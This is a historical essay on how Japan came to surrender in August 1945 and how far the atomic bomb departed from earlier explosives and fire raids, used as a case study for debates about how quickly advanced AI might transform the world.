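# Did nuclear weapons change world politics quickly or slowly? Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the meaning of a decisive technology

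## The last weeks of the war with Japan, and what "takeoff" means

On 6 August 1945 an American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Three days later another dropped a second bomb on Nagasaki. Between the two attacks the Soviet Union declared war on Japan and invaded Manchuria, the region of north-eastern China that Japan had controlled since the early 1930s. On 15 August Emperor Hirohito told his subjects by radio that the war was over. The historian Richard Frank estimates that the two bombs killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents.

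Because the war ended nine days after Hiroshima, many people see the bomb as the clearest example of a technology that arrived abruptly and was immediately decisive. The example often comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a debate in which it is used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to overtake humans very suddenly. He argues that a country goes from having no atomic bomb to having one, without a slightly worse version coming first as a warning. Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered, and about how much the United States gained from being the only country with the bomb for the next four years.

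### Japan in the summer of 1945

By the summer of 1945 Japan could not win the war, and most of its leaders knew it. The navy had lost nearly all its large warships. American submarines and mines had cut off most of the country's imported oil, ore and food, and B-29 bombers had burned large parts of Tokyo and dozens of other cities. Okinawa, the last big island on the way to the home islands, fell in June. The fire raids continued into August. According to Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, they killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days before Hiroshima.

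The army, though, still had the means to fight at home. *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) counted 2.5 million combat-equipped troops and 9,000 kamikaze aircraft in the home islands at the surrender. It was a report of the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American inquiry into the effects of air attack, whose staff interrogated more than 700 Japanese officers, officials and industrialists after the war. In Ketsu-Go, the army's plan for defending the homeland, planners expected an American landing on Kyushu, the southernmost of the main islands, and Washington had scheduled one for 1 November. They meant to make the landing so bloody that the Americans would offer better terms than unconditional surrender.

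Ketsu-Go, Japan's plan to defend the home islands, assumed that the Americans would invade and that the Soviet Union would stay neutral. If the Americans only blockaded and bombed Japan, the army would never get the battle it had planned for. Soviet neutrality mattered because Japan had been moving troops, equipment and munitions out of Manchuria to strengthen the home islands. Historians disagree about which assumption failed in August and whether the army admitted it.

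Soviet neutrality also mattered for diplomacy. Moscow had given notice in April 1945 that it would not renew its 1941 neutrality pact with Japan, but Japan's leaders still hoped Stalin would mediate between them and the Americans. In July they asked him to receive Prince Konoe, a former prime minister, as the emperor's personal envoy. The Soviet foreign ministry replied on 13 July that Stalin and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were about to leave for the Potsdam conference and could not answer until they returned. Stalin had already promised the Allies at Yalta in February that he would join the war against Japan.

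Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, repeatedly cabled his foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, that the approach was hopeless. He urged the government to surrender on the single condition that the imperial house survive, and warned that delay would reduce the country "to ashes". Togo refused. American codebreakers were reading the exchange. As Burr notes, Frank, Barton Bernstein and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, three historians who differ about much else, all take these intercepts as evidence that Japan was far from ready to surrender. That is compatible with the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's finding that by late July none of Japan's top leaders objected to ending the war, because they had not agreed on terms that the Allies might accept.

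Above all, they wanted any terms to preserve the *kokutai*, the "national polity" centred on the imperial house. The word had no fixed meaning. On a narrow reading it required only that the dynasty continue, which a constitutional monarchy could satisfy. Ultranationalists took it to mean the sovereignty of a living god whose powers no law could limit, and no Allied government would have accepted that. This difference shaped the bargaining of the last week.

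### Who could decide

The Supreme War Council, which the government had set up in August 1944, was responsible for war policy. Its six members in the summer of 1945 were the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, a retired admiral; Togo; the army minister, Korechika Anami; the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai; the army chief of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu; and the navy chief of staff, Soemu Toyoda. American Heritage points out that Togo was the only civilian.

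The council needed the agreement of all six members, and the full cabinet then had to ratify its decision, also unanimously. If the six stayed divided, the war went on, because continuing it required no new decision. Anami might also have brought down the government by resigning, but he never did. Fear made the deadlock harder to break. Suzuki told American interrogators that opponents of peace would probably have attacked or even assassinated him if they had learned he was exploring it, so in public he called for a fight to the finish. Toyoda recalled that no one proposed peace at one council meeting in June because it was hard for any one member to do so in front of so many people, including outside officials.

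The emperor stood above the council. By custom he approved what his ministers had already settled, though a divided council could ask him to choose between alternatives. According to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, the government could request a conference in the emperor's presence only if both chiefs of staff signed the request, and both chiefs opposed surrender on the terms offered. But the emperor could call such a conference himself at any time.

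### From the Potsdam Proclamation to the broadcast

On 26 July the Allies called for the unconditional surrender of all Japanese armed forces and said the alternative was "prompt and utter destruction". Under their terms, which the U.S. Department of State's *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments* prints in full, the Allies would occupy points in Japan, confine its sovereignty to the four main islands and some minor ones, disarm its soldiers and let them go home, punish war criminals, and permit enough industry to sustain the economy. They would leave once the Japanese people had freely chosen a peaceful government.

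The proclamation did not mention the emperor. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had tried to preserve a clause promising that the dynasty could continue, and President Truman assured him that diplomats could convey such a promise later. It also did not mention the atomic bomb, which American scientists had first tested in New Mexico ten days earlier. Stalin had not signed the proclamation because Truman and Churchill had not asked him to, and Togo took the missing signature as a reason to keep waiting for Moscow.

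On 25 July, the day before the proclamation, General Thomas Handy in Washington had signed the order for the atomic attacks. It listed four possible targets for the first bomb and directed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The attack on Nagasaki therefore needed no new decision from Truman.

In the table, Tokyo time is six hours ahead of Moscow and thirteen ahead of Washington, which was on wartime daylight saving time. Most of the times for meetings in Tokyo come from the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, which relied on participants' memories, so they are approximate.

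| Tokyo time | Event | Time elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Suzuki tells reporters that his government will ignore (*mokusatsu*) the proclamation | |
| 6 August, 08:15 | Atomic bomb on Hiroshima | 5 August, 19:15, Washington |
| 7 August, about 00:00 | Truman announces that the weapon was an atomic bomb | 6 August, 11:00, Washington |
| 7 August, afternoon | The cabinet meets; the army asks to wait for its investigators' report | |
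| 8 August | Hirohito tells Togo that he wants the war to end soon | |
| 8 August, 23:00 | Molotov receives Sato and hands him a declaration of war | 8 August, 17:00, Moscow |
| 9 August, about 04:00 | The Japanese government learns of the Soviet attack from a news agency | 8 August, 22:00, Moscow |
| 9 August, 10:00 | The Supreme War Council meets and splits three against three | 8 August, 21:00, Washington |
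| 9 August, 11:02 | Atomic bomb on Nagasaki | 8 August, 22:02, Washington |
| 9 August, to 20:00 | The cabinet fails to agree | |
| 9 August, 23:30 | First imperial conference opens | 9 August, 10:30, Washington |
| 10 August, about 03:00 | Hirohito sides with Togo | 9 August, 14:00, Washington |
| 10 August, about 07:00 | The government cables a conditional acceptance through Switzerland | 9 August, 18:00, Washington |
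| 12 August, about 04:00 | The American reply, the Byrnes note, reaches Tokyo by radio | 11 August, 15:00, Washington |
| 13 August | Thirteen ministers favour accepting the note and three oppose it | |
| 14 August, 10:00 | Second imperial conference; Hirohito decides for acceptance | 13 August, 21:00, Washington |
| 14–15 August, night | Army officers attempt a coup and fail | |
| 15 August, 08:00 | Truman announces the surrender | 14 August, 19:00, Washington |
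| 15 August, 12:00 | Hirohito's broadcast | 14 August, 23:00, Washington |

The council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima. At the cabinet meeting of 7 August, the army doubted that the weapon had been an atomic bomb. Historians dispute how hard Togo pressed for surrender at that meeting. The same day, he cabled Ambassador Sato to get an answer from the Soviets at once. When Molotov agreed to see Sato on 8 August, the Japanese expected to hear about Konoe's visit.

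At the meeting on 9 August all six men were prepared to accept the Potsdam terms in some form. Suzuki, Togo and Yonai attached one condition, that the emperor's position remain as it was. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda wanted three more: no occupation of the homeland, disarmament by the Japanese themselves, and war crimes trials conducted by Japan. The news from Nagasaki arrived during the argument, and neither side changed its position. The cabinet divided in much the same way that afternoon, with nine ministers favouring one condition, three favouring all four, and three in between.

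So Suzuki brought the dispute to the emperor. Each man stated his view in a shelter beneath the palace, and then Suzuki took the unusual step of asking Hirohito to settle the question. Hirohito chose acceptance with one condition. According to the cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, the emperor remarked that the military's performance had fallen far short of its plans. Togo had come with a condition based on the narrow reading of the *kokutai*, but during the night Kiichiro Hiranuma, the president of the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, got the broad reading into the text. The message to the Allies reserved the emperor's "prerogatives" as "a sovereign ruler".

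Truman's government would not grant that, but its reply, sent in the name of Secretary of State James Byrnes, did not openly reject the condition. It placed the emperor and the Japanese government under the authority of the Allied supreme commander. Burr reads the wording as vague enough for the Japanese to believe they could settle the emperor's future role themselves. Stimson wanted the reply sent quickly so that the Americans could take control of Japan before the Russians had a claim to share in the occupation. Truman had meanwhile ordered a halt to atomic bombing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected a third weapon to be ready some time after 17 August.

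The note reopened the quarrel in Tokyo. The two chiefs of staff held that no earthly authority could stand above the emperor, and on the evening of 13 August they refused to sign the request for another imperial conference. The next morning Suzuki bypassed them by asking Hirohito to call the conference himself. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda again argued for seeking a clearer answer from the Americans or fighting on, and Hirohito again overruled them. Nobody in Washington could be sure of this outcome. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes a British embassy telegram that shows Truman was considering a third atomic attack only hours before the Japanese acceptance reached him. On the night of 14 August, rebel officers in Tokyo searched for the speech Hirohito had recorded for the radio but did not find it. Anami killed himself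 before morning. The speech, broadcast at noon, did not use the word "surrender".

### Three questions about the bombs

Arguments about Hiroshima tend to mix up three questions: why the American government used the bombs, whether it was right to, and whether the bombs made Japan surrender. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Truman may have ordered the attacks purely to end the war, even if it was the Soviet declaration of war that moved Hirohito. And even if the bombs did bring about the surrender, a reader may still judge the killing of so many civilians indefensible. The questions also need different evidence. Historians have to look for American motives in American records, and for the cause of the surrender in what a handful of men in Tokyo thought and said over about ten days. The moral question requires some of both kinds of evidence, a view of what else the Americans could have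 done, and an ethical standard.

For decades most of the American debate concerned the first two. Stimson, by then retired, defended the attacks in *Harper's* in February 1947, after John Hersey's *Hiroshima* and protests from church groups had unsettled American readers. He argued that the bombs had spared both sides an invasion that would have killed far more people. In 1965 the historian Gar Alperovitz responded in *Atomic Diplomacy* that a wish to impress the Soviet Union was central to American policy on the bomb. He and later revisionists held that Japan was already close to surrender and that Truman had other ways to end the war. Traditionalists replied that militarists still controlled the Japanese government and that only the bombs could have made an invasion unnecessary.

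Some writers had taken up the third question early. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) claimed that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or any plan to invade. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1955) called the usual emphasis on the bombs and Soviet entry misleading, and traced the decision to surrender back through the whole course of the war. But the Survey's evidence was weak on the critical points. Its interrogators could not question Togo, whom the Allies were holding for trial, or Anami, who was dead, and they chose not to question Hirohito. The Survey also gave most of the credit to air power, whose achievements it had been assigned to judge.

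Important Japanese material became available after Hirohito died in 1989. History News Network's *What Recent Scholarship Concludes About Hiroshima* (2005) summarises J. Samuel Walker's survey of the resulting work. Walker, the historian of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, credits Frank's *Downfall* (1999) with showing beyond reasonable doubt that the Japanese government had not decided to surrender before Hiroshima. The Japanese historian Sadao Asada had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. That finding undercut the revisionist claim that Japan was about to surrender, but it left the cause of the surrender open, since the bomb and the Soviet declaration of war came less than three days apart.

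Hasegawa, who used Soviet as well as Japanese archives, complained that American historians had studied the motives for using the bomb but paid too little attention to its effects, and had treated the Soviet attack as a sideshow. He gives that attack more weight than the bombs in explaining Japan's surrender, while Asada and Frank give more weight to the bombs. The publisher of *The End of the Pacific War* says its five contributors, who include Hasegawa, Bernstein and Frank, "agree to disagree".

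### Fast and slow takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects transform the world. They disagree about how long that period will last, and they measure it in different ways.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures a takeoff by how long machines take to go from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. He calls the takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days.

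In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the definition wouldn't separate slow takeoffs from fast ones, because output that doubles in a single year has normally also doubled over the four years that include it. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing at nearly 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. A slow takeoff therefore includes a period of growth far outside modern experience, which gives people time to notice, while a fast takeoff skips that period.

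The same events can count as slow under one definition and fast under the other. Suppose that AI systems well below human level doubled world output in four years, and that the step from human level to far beyond it then took a week. Christiano would call that slow and Bostrom would call it fast. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that output is overrated as a way to judge takeoff. The atomic bomb gives that view some support. It could destroy a city in an instant, but its arrival would be hard to see in a chart of world production, so its suddenness has to be measured by other things, such as the explosive force of a single weapon or the behaviour of governments.

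Bostrom also supplied the usual term, *decisive strategic advantage*, for what a fast takeoff might give whoever is ahead. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. That is much more than winning a war requires, since a weapon might force one exhausted enemy to surrender and still leave its owner unable to dictate to anyone else. Only the United States had atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, so those four years are the obvious place to look for such an advantage.

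The comparison with AI therefore depends on two questions about nuclear weapons. How suddenly did they change both what a weapon could do and how states dealt with one another? And how decisive were they, first in ending the war with Japan and then for the only country that had them?

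## How far the atomic bomb departed from earlier explosives and bombing raids

The atomic bomb's departure from earlier explosives looks most abrupt when measured by energy per kilogram. Engineers express this as a *relative effectiveness factor*, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the explosion from one kilogram of a given explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compiles these factors from gunpowder onwards, and they hardly changed in the more than eleven centuries before nuclear weapons. As Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by 1940, whereas the best one in 1945 was 4,500 times as effective.

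AI Impacts fitted an exponential curve to the earlier record and estimated that, at the old rate of improvement, explosives would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the strength of Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb. Going from a factor just under 2 to one of 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, so the estimate implies that explosives had been doubling in strength roughly every 600 years.

The figure of 7,000 years depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier record. AI Impacts reports that it stays above 3,000 years if the exponential leaves out gunpowder, the oldest data point, or if a straight line replaces the exponential. But a straight line should give a far higher figure, because explosives had gained less than two units of TNT since about the year 800, and at that pace another 4,500 units would take more than two million years. The figure in years therefore mostly reflects how flat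 the earlier record was, and 7,000 is not a reliable measurement. The jump itself is not in doubt. If anything, 4,500 is too low, because it counts the weight of the whole bomb, while the factors for older explosives count only the explosive.

The gap exists because a chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging its atoms into new molecules, while fission splits the nucleus of the atom, which much stronger forces hold together. According to *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, another report of the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, a pound of exploding nitroglycerine would warm 150 pounds of water by 18 degrees Fahrenheit, and a pound of uranium would do the same for 2 billion pounds, about 13 million times as much. Fat Man fell far short of that ratio because most of its weight was not nuclear fuel and much of the fuel did not split.

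Weapons designers had no energy source between chemical and nuclear reactions to use as an intermediate step. Grace therefore attributes the jump to the move from chemistry to nuclear physics. She argues that the chain reaction can't explain it, since older explosives relied on chain reactions too. She also considers what would have happened if the first nuclear weapons had been weak and improved steadily. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first test, so even steady improvement over that period would have meant about a thousand years of progress at the old rate every year.

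Nuclear weapons kept improving after 1945. Grace estimates that the best weapons of 1960 were 5 million times as effective as TNT and about 1,100 times as effective as the bombs of 1945. The 1945 bombs were a little over 2,000 times as effective as the best chemical explosive. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from 1945 to 1960 was therefore nearly as large as the gain from chemical explosives to the first atomic bombs.

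### Energy per dollar

Someone who expects technology to advance smoothly could accept that the atomic bomb was a leap in energy per kilogram but question whether it was also a leap in energy per dollar. AI Impacts notes that some theories of continuous progress predict steady gains in value for money much more firmly than steady gains in energy per kilogram, so it compared the cost of a ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars.

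The price of a single bomb comes from an anecdote. Just before take-off, Admiral Purnell asked Charles Sweeney, who flew the Nagasaki mission, whether he knew what his bomb had cost. Sweeney said about $25 million, which is about $335 million in 2014 money. That is the marginal cost, the price of one more bomb once the factories exist. For an average cost, AI Impacts took an estimate of $20 billion for the whole Manhattan Project, the American programme that developed the bomb, and divided it among the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. With 20,000 tons of TNT equivalent in each bomb, the sums are:

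- **Marginal cost:** $335 million ÷ 20,000 tons = about $16,800 per ton
- **Average cost:** $20 billion ÷ (9 × 20,000 tons) = about $111,000 per ton

TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. Ammonium nitrate, which manufacturers mixed with TNT to fill many wartime bombs, cost about $5,600 for the same energy. Per unit of energy, the first atomic bombs cost about 1.6 times as much as TNT counting only the cost of making one more bomb, and on average more than ten times as much counting the whole project. Another estimate of the project's cost, $26 billion, would raise that average to about $144,000 for the energy of a ton of TNT.

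AI Impacts rightly calls this evidence weak. The nuclear figure covers a complete weapon, but the TNT figure leaves out the casing, fuse and assembly, so a finished conventional bomb must have cost more per ton than the comparison allows. The TNT price also dates from about 1920. AI Impacts found no long series of prices, so it had no trend against which to measure a discontinuity. At most, the figures show that nuclear explosives were not spectacularly cheap in 1945.

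Nuclear weapons became cheap later. A 2013 American plan to build some 3,000 weapons for $60 billion works out at about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent if each weapon yields 50 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). This figure is also rough, because some of those weapons may be refurbished old ones.

### Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

A bomb's energy is a poor guide to how much of a city it will destroy. In the statement that opens *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima and said the bomb had more than 2,000 times the blast power of the British Grand Slam, the largest bomb used until then. The damage did not increase in proportion. At Nagasaki, the blast caused structural damage to brick buildings out to about 6,000 feet. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* estimates that a ten-ton conventional bomb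 would do the same out to 400 feet, which means the atomic bomb damaged an area 225 times as large. Blast spreads in three dimensions, so its radius grows only with about the cube root of the energy, and much of the energy of a very large explosion is wasted over a flat city.

American bombers had also learned to destroy cities by fire, which needs much less explosive energy. Until March 1945 the B-29s had mostly bombed factories from about 30,000 feet, and fewer than a tenth of their bombs hit the target area. On the night of 9–10 March they attacked Tokyo with incendiaries from much lower down. The fire, according to a Survey account in *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory*, swept over 15 square miles in six hours. The Survey set that raid beside the two atomic attacks and the average of 93 raids on Japanese cities:

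| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9–10 March | Average of 93 raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Bomb load | 1 atomic bomb | 1 atomic bomb | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |
| Inhabitants per square mile | 35,000 | 65,000 | 130,000 | unknown |

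The death tolls are the least certain numbers in the table. *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives a range from 80,000 to more than 100,000 for Tokyo, and other writers go up to 120,000. In *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Wellerstein (2020) says the true figure for the atomic attacks is probably unknowable. An excerpt from that article at Bunk describes two clusters of estimates. Those from the 1940s give about 70,000 dead at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki, while a 1977 re-estimation gives about 140,000 and 70,000.

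On any of these estimates, the Tokyo raid had already killed a number of people comparable to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs, and burned more than three times the area. But Tokyo was far bigger and more crowded. Wellerstein calculates that the fire raid killed at most 7 per cent of the people living in the districts under attack, whereas the atomic bombs killed between 26 and 46 per cent of Hiroshima's population and between 15 and 30 per cent of Nagasaki's. Dividing the Survey's figures for deaths per square mile by its figures for inhabitants per square mile gives about 43 per cent for Hiroshima, 31 per cent for Nagasaki and 4 per cent for Tokyo.

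To separate the effect of the weapon from that of the target, Wellerstein estimated what the Hiroshima bomb would have done to Tokyo. He applied Hiroshima's death rates at each distance from the explosion to a 1940 map of Tokyo's population density. He got between 213,000 and 344,000 deaths with the bomb above Honjo, roughly the centre of the March raid. Moving it one kilometre to the more crowded Asakusa district raised the range to between 267,000 and 381,000. The bomb would have destroyed perhaps five square miles, a third of the area burned in the March raid, and killed two to four times as many people. He calls this a rough estimate, since it ignores differences in buildings and in the time of day.

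Some of the atomic bomb's deadliness came from its novelty. People in Hiroshima had heard an alert, but the all-clear followed because so few aircraft were in sight, and they had not taken shelter. Nagasaki had tunnels for about 100,000 people, but only some 400 were inside when the bomb exploded, because the authorities failed to sound the alarm properly. According to the summary report of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, everyone in those tunnels survived except people near the entrances, even almost directly below the explosion. Another country with warning and shelters would have suffered less from the same weapon.

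The bomb harmed industry less than it harmed people. Hiroshima's big factories, which produced 74 per cent of the city's industrial output, stood on its edge and were almost undamaged. The Survey thought they could have returned to nearly normal production within 30 days. Through trains were running again on 8 August. Nagasaki's industry suffered more because the bomb exploded over the Mitsubishi works, destroying more than half the value of both the arms plant and the steelworks.

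### Where Hiroshima ranked among the burned cities

In *The Bomb Didn't Beat Japan ... Stalin Did*, a reprint of an earlier *Foreign Policy* article, the independent scholar Ward Wilson (2021) argues that Hiroshima would not have looked exceptional from Tokyo. Wilson, who credits the Soviet attack with ending the war, counts 68 Japanese cities bombed by American aircraft in the summer of 1945. Among them, he ranks Hiroshima second in civilian deaths, fourth in square miles destroyed and seventeenth in the percentage of the city destroyed. He says 26 cities came under attack in the three weeks before Hiroshima, and eight of them lost at least as large a share of their buildings as Hiroshima did.

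By the Survey's figures, Hiroshima ranks second in deaths, slightly behind Tokyo. It ranks first if the 1977 estimate of 140,000 deaths is right, since that exceeds even the 120,000 that Wilson gives for Tokyo. The Tokyo raid took place in March, however, and Hiroshima stood out from the raids that Japan's leaders had been hearing about in July. Wilson (2007) acknowledged in *The Winning Weapon?* that none of the cities in his three-week sample had as many casualties. By the Survey's count, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 40 times as many people as the average raid. Other large fires had killed surprisingly few people. One attack destroyed 47 per cent of Yokohama, a city of 900,000, but killed fewer than 5,000.

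Hiroshima plausibly ranks fourth by area destroyed, though the Survey's summary contains no ranking to confirm this, and the rank depends on whether one counts raids or cities. Tokyo alone had at least two bigger fires. *Perdition*, a study of the raid of 13–14 April, puts that night's burned area at 11.4 square miles and the dead at 2,459. In ten days of March, bombers burned 31 square miles of Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe.

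The percentage ranking is the least informative of Wilson's three rankings, because small places burn down more completely than big ones. Toyama, 99.5 per cent destroyed by his figures, was about the size of wartime Chattanooga, Tennessee, and by then American planners had moved on to towns of 30,000 people. Hiroshima lost more than four of its seven densely built square miles, well above the 40 per cent average for the 66 cities bombed conventionally.

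Wilson also argues from explosive power, but his figures are flawed. He describes a typical raid as 500 bombers dropping 4 to 5 kilotons, which would make the Hiroshima bomb, at about 16 kilotons, only three or four times as powerful. In 2007 he put each bomber's load at 8,000 to 10,000 pounds, but 500 such loads come to about 2 to 2.5 kilotons. His later article doubles the load per aircraft, which corrects the multiplication. But the average raid in the Survey was much smaller, with 173 aircraft dropping 1.1 kilotons of bombs. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was some fourteen times that tonnage.

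Yet the Survey's engineers give better support for Wilson's conclusion than he does. They estimated that 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, less than the load of two average raids, would have matched the damage and casualties at Hiroshima. That total included 500 tons of fragmentation bombs to kill and injure people. The force wasted at the centre of a single huge explosion, which Wilson also mentions, offsets most of the atomic bomb's advantage in explosive power over a conventional raid. Whether the destruction influenced Japan's leaders is a separate question.

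### Aircraft and hours per city

The difference is clearest in the number of aircraft an attack required. The Survey's engineers estimated that it would have taken 210 B-29s to carry those 2,100 tons to Hiroshima, and 120 for the attack on Nagasaki; the summary report gives 220 and 125. These estimates assume ten tons of bombs per aircraft. At the average raid's load of about six and a half tons, Hiroshima would have required more than 320. In each of the August attacks, one aircraft carried the bomb and a handful of others observed or checked the weather.

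The atomic bomb also shortened the attack, and the main effect was to remove the warning. The April raid on Tokyo lasted from 10.57 p.m. to 2.36 a.m., and people on the ground could hear hundreds of engines coming and run. At Hiroshima the flash lasted a fraction of a second and the blast followed within seconds, though the fires kept spreading for hours. The reduction in time was smaller than the reduction in aircraft, since the bombers had needed less than an hour to attack Yokohama.

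Energy per dollar leaves out the cost of delivery. An air force pays for aircraft, crews, fuel and airfields as well as explosives, and using one bomber in place of 210 is an enormous saving. At AI Impacts' price for TNT, 2,100 tons of conventional bombs would cost about $22 million, against $335 million for the atomic bomb. The atomic attack would therefore be cheaper only if sending the other 209 bombers cost more than about $1.5 million each, in 2014 dollars. This estimate is rough, because it prices incendiaries as TNT and leaves out bomb casings, but it suggests that the saving in aircraft did not obviously pay for the bomb in 1945, even without counting the factories.

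Japan's weak defences reduced the atomic bomb's advantage over conventional raids. In ten days of March the B-29s flew 1,595 sorties and lost 22 aircraft. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Japan Devastated* gives a loss rate of 1.9 per cent for the fire raids as a whole, at which a force of 210 would lose four bombers. The Americans could already reach almost any Japanese city with losses they were willing to accept. Against strong defences the new weapon would have been worth more, since only one aircraft had to get through. It would also have been riskier to use, because losing that aircraft meant losing the entire attack. Lone B-29s crossed Japan in August largely because the Japanese took them for weather or reconnaissance flights, a mistake that a forewarned enemy would stop making.

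The supply of atomic bombs was the tighter limit. Wilson notes that the bomb project's schedule called for ten bombs by the end of November, or two or three a month. The conventional force dropped 42,700 tons of bombs in July and planned to reach 115,000 tons a month. If the Hiroshima attack equaled 2,100 tons of conventional bombs, July's tonnage equaled about 20 atomic attacks and the planned monthly total about 55, although much of that tonnage went to targets other than cities. For the rest of 1945, atomic bombs could have added only modestly to the number of cities the United States could destroy.

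American planners nevertheless adjusted their calculations quickly. Seven weeks after Hiroshima, officers were already working out how many bombs each city would require. A memorandum of 26 September 1945, in the correspondence of the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that built the bomb, replied to General Lauris Norstad's questions about how many atomic bombs the country should stock. The estimates had assumed that each bomb would totally destroy four square miles, and the memorandum recommended assuming at least twice that area.

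| Measure | Before the atomic bomb | The first atomic bombs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram | Less than 2 times TNT | About 4,500 times TNT | Huge jump, far off the earlier trend |
| Blast power of one weapon | Grand Slam | More than 2,000 times Grand Slam | Huge jump |
| Area of blast damage to brick buildings, per weapon | Radius of 400 feet for a ten-ton bomb | Radius of about 6,000 feet | Large jump, about 225 times |
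| Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | About $10,500 for bare TNT | About $16,800 marginal, $111,000 average | No sign of a jump, on weak evidence |
| Area destroyed in one raid | 1.8 square miles on average, 15.8 at Tokyo | 4.7 and 1.8 square miles | Within the earlier range |
| Deaths in one raid | 1,850 on average, 80,000–120,000 at Tokyo | 70,000–140,000 and 35,000–70,000 | Close to Tokyo, far above other raids |
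| Share of people killed in the destroyed area | About 4 per cent at Tokyo | About 43 and 31 per cent | Roughly eight- to tenfold jump, partly due to surprise |
| Bombers needed for Hiroshima's destruction | At least 210 | 1, plus escorts | Huge jump |
| Duration of the attack | Under an hour to several hours | Seconds, then fire | Clear jump, chiefly in loss of warning |
| Hiroshima-sized attacks possible per month in late 1945 | About 20 at July's tonnage | Two or three | No jump while bombs were scarce |

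## The argument that the atomic bombs decided the surrender

The Hiroshima bomb burned a smaller area than the March raid on Tokyo, and that raid had not made Japan surrender. Anyone who credits the bomb with ending the war therefore has to show that Japan's leaders reacted to it differently. Sadao Asada, a historian at Doshisha University, tried to show this in a 1998 article. Richard Frank, a former attorney who writes on the Pacific war, tried to show it a year later in *Downfall*.

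Asada makes a stronger claim than Frank. History News Network quotes him as writing that "it was the Hiroshima bomb that compelled them to face the reality of defeat". Frank has always given several causes. In his 2015 paper *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, he attributes the emperor's decision to lost faith in Ketsu-Go, the combined effect of conventional and atomic bombing, and fear of a revolt at home.

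They argue that Hiroshima changed the minds of the key decision-makers before the Soviet Union attacked, that the bomb made Ketsu-Go pointless because the Americans no longer needed to land, and that it allowed the army to surrender without admitting failure. Hasegawa has answered nearly every point.

### What Hiroshima changed on 7 and 8 August

If Togo, Suzuki and Hirohito had already decided to accept the Potsdam terms by the evening of 8 August, the Soviet attack can't have persuaded them.

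Asada begins with the cabinet meeting on the afternoon of 7 August. In his account, Togo told the ministers that the new weapon had transformed the military situation and gave the army ample grounds for ending the war, and he proposed that they consider surrender at once on the Potsdam terms. That would have been a big change of policy, because Togo had wanted to hear from Moscow before answering the Allies. Frank gives the same account, but Hasegawa points out that Frank took it from Asada, so it isn't independent evidence.

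Togo did not mention such a proposal in his memoirs or in his notes of September 1945. The claim that he made it comes from the postwar interrogation of Sakomizu, the cabinet secretary. When Atsushi Oi, who interviewed Japanese leaders for the American occupation, asked about it, Togo said only that he had reported the American broadcasts. According to the broadcasts, the bomb would revolutionise warfare and more bombs would fall unless Japan accepted peace. When the army asked to wait, Togo did not press the matter. The ministers also agreed to protest, through the Red Cross and the Swiss, that the bomb violated the ban on poison gas.

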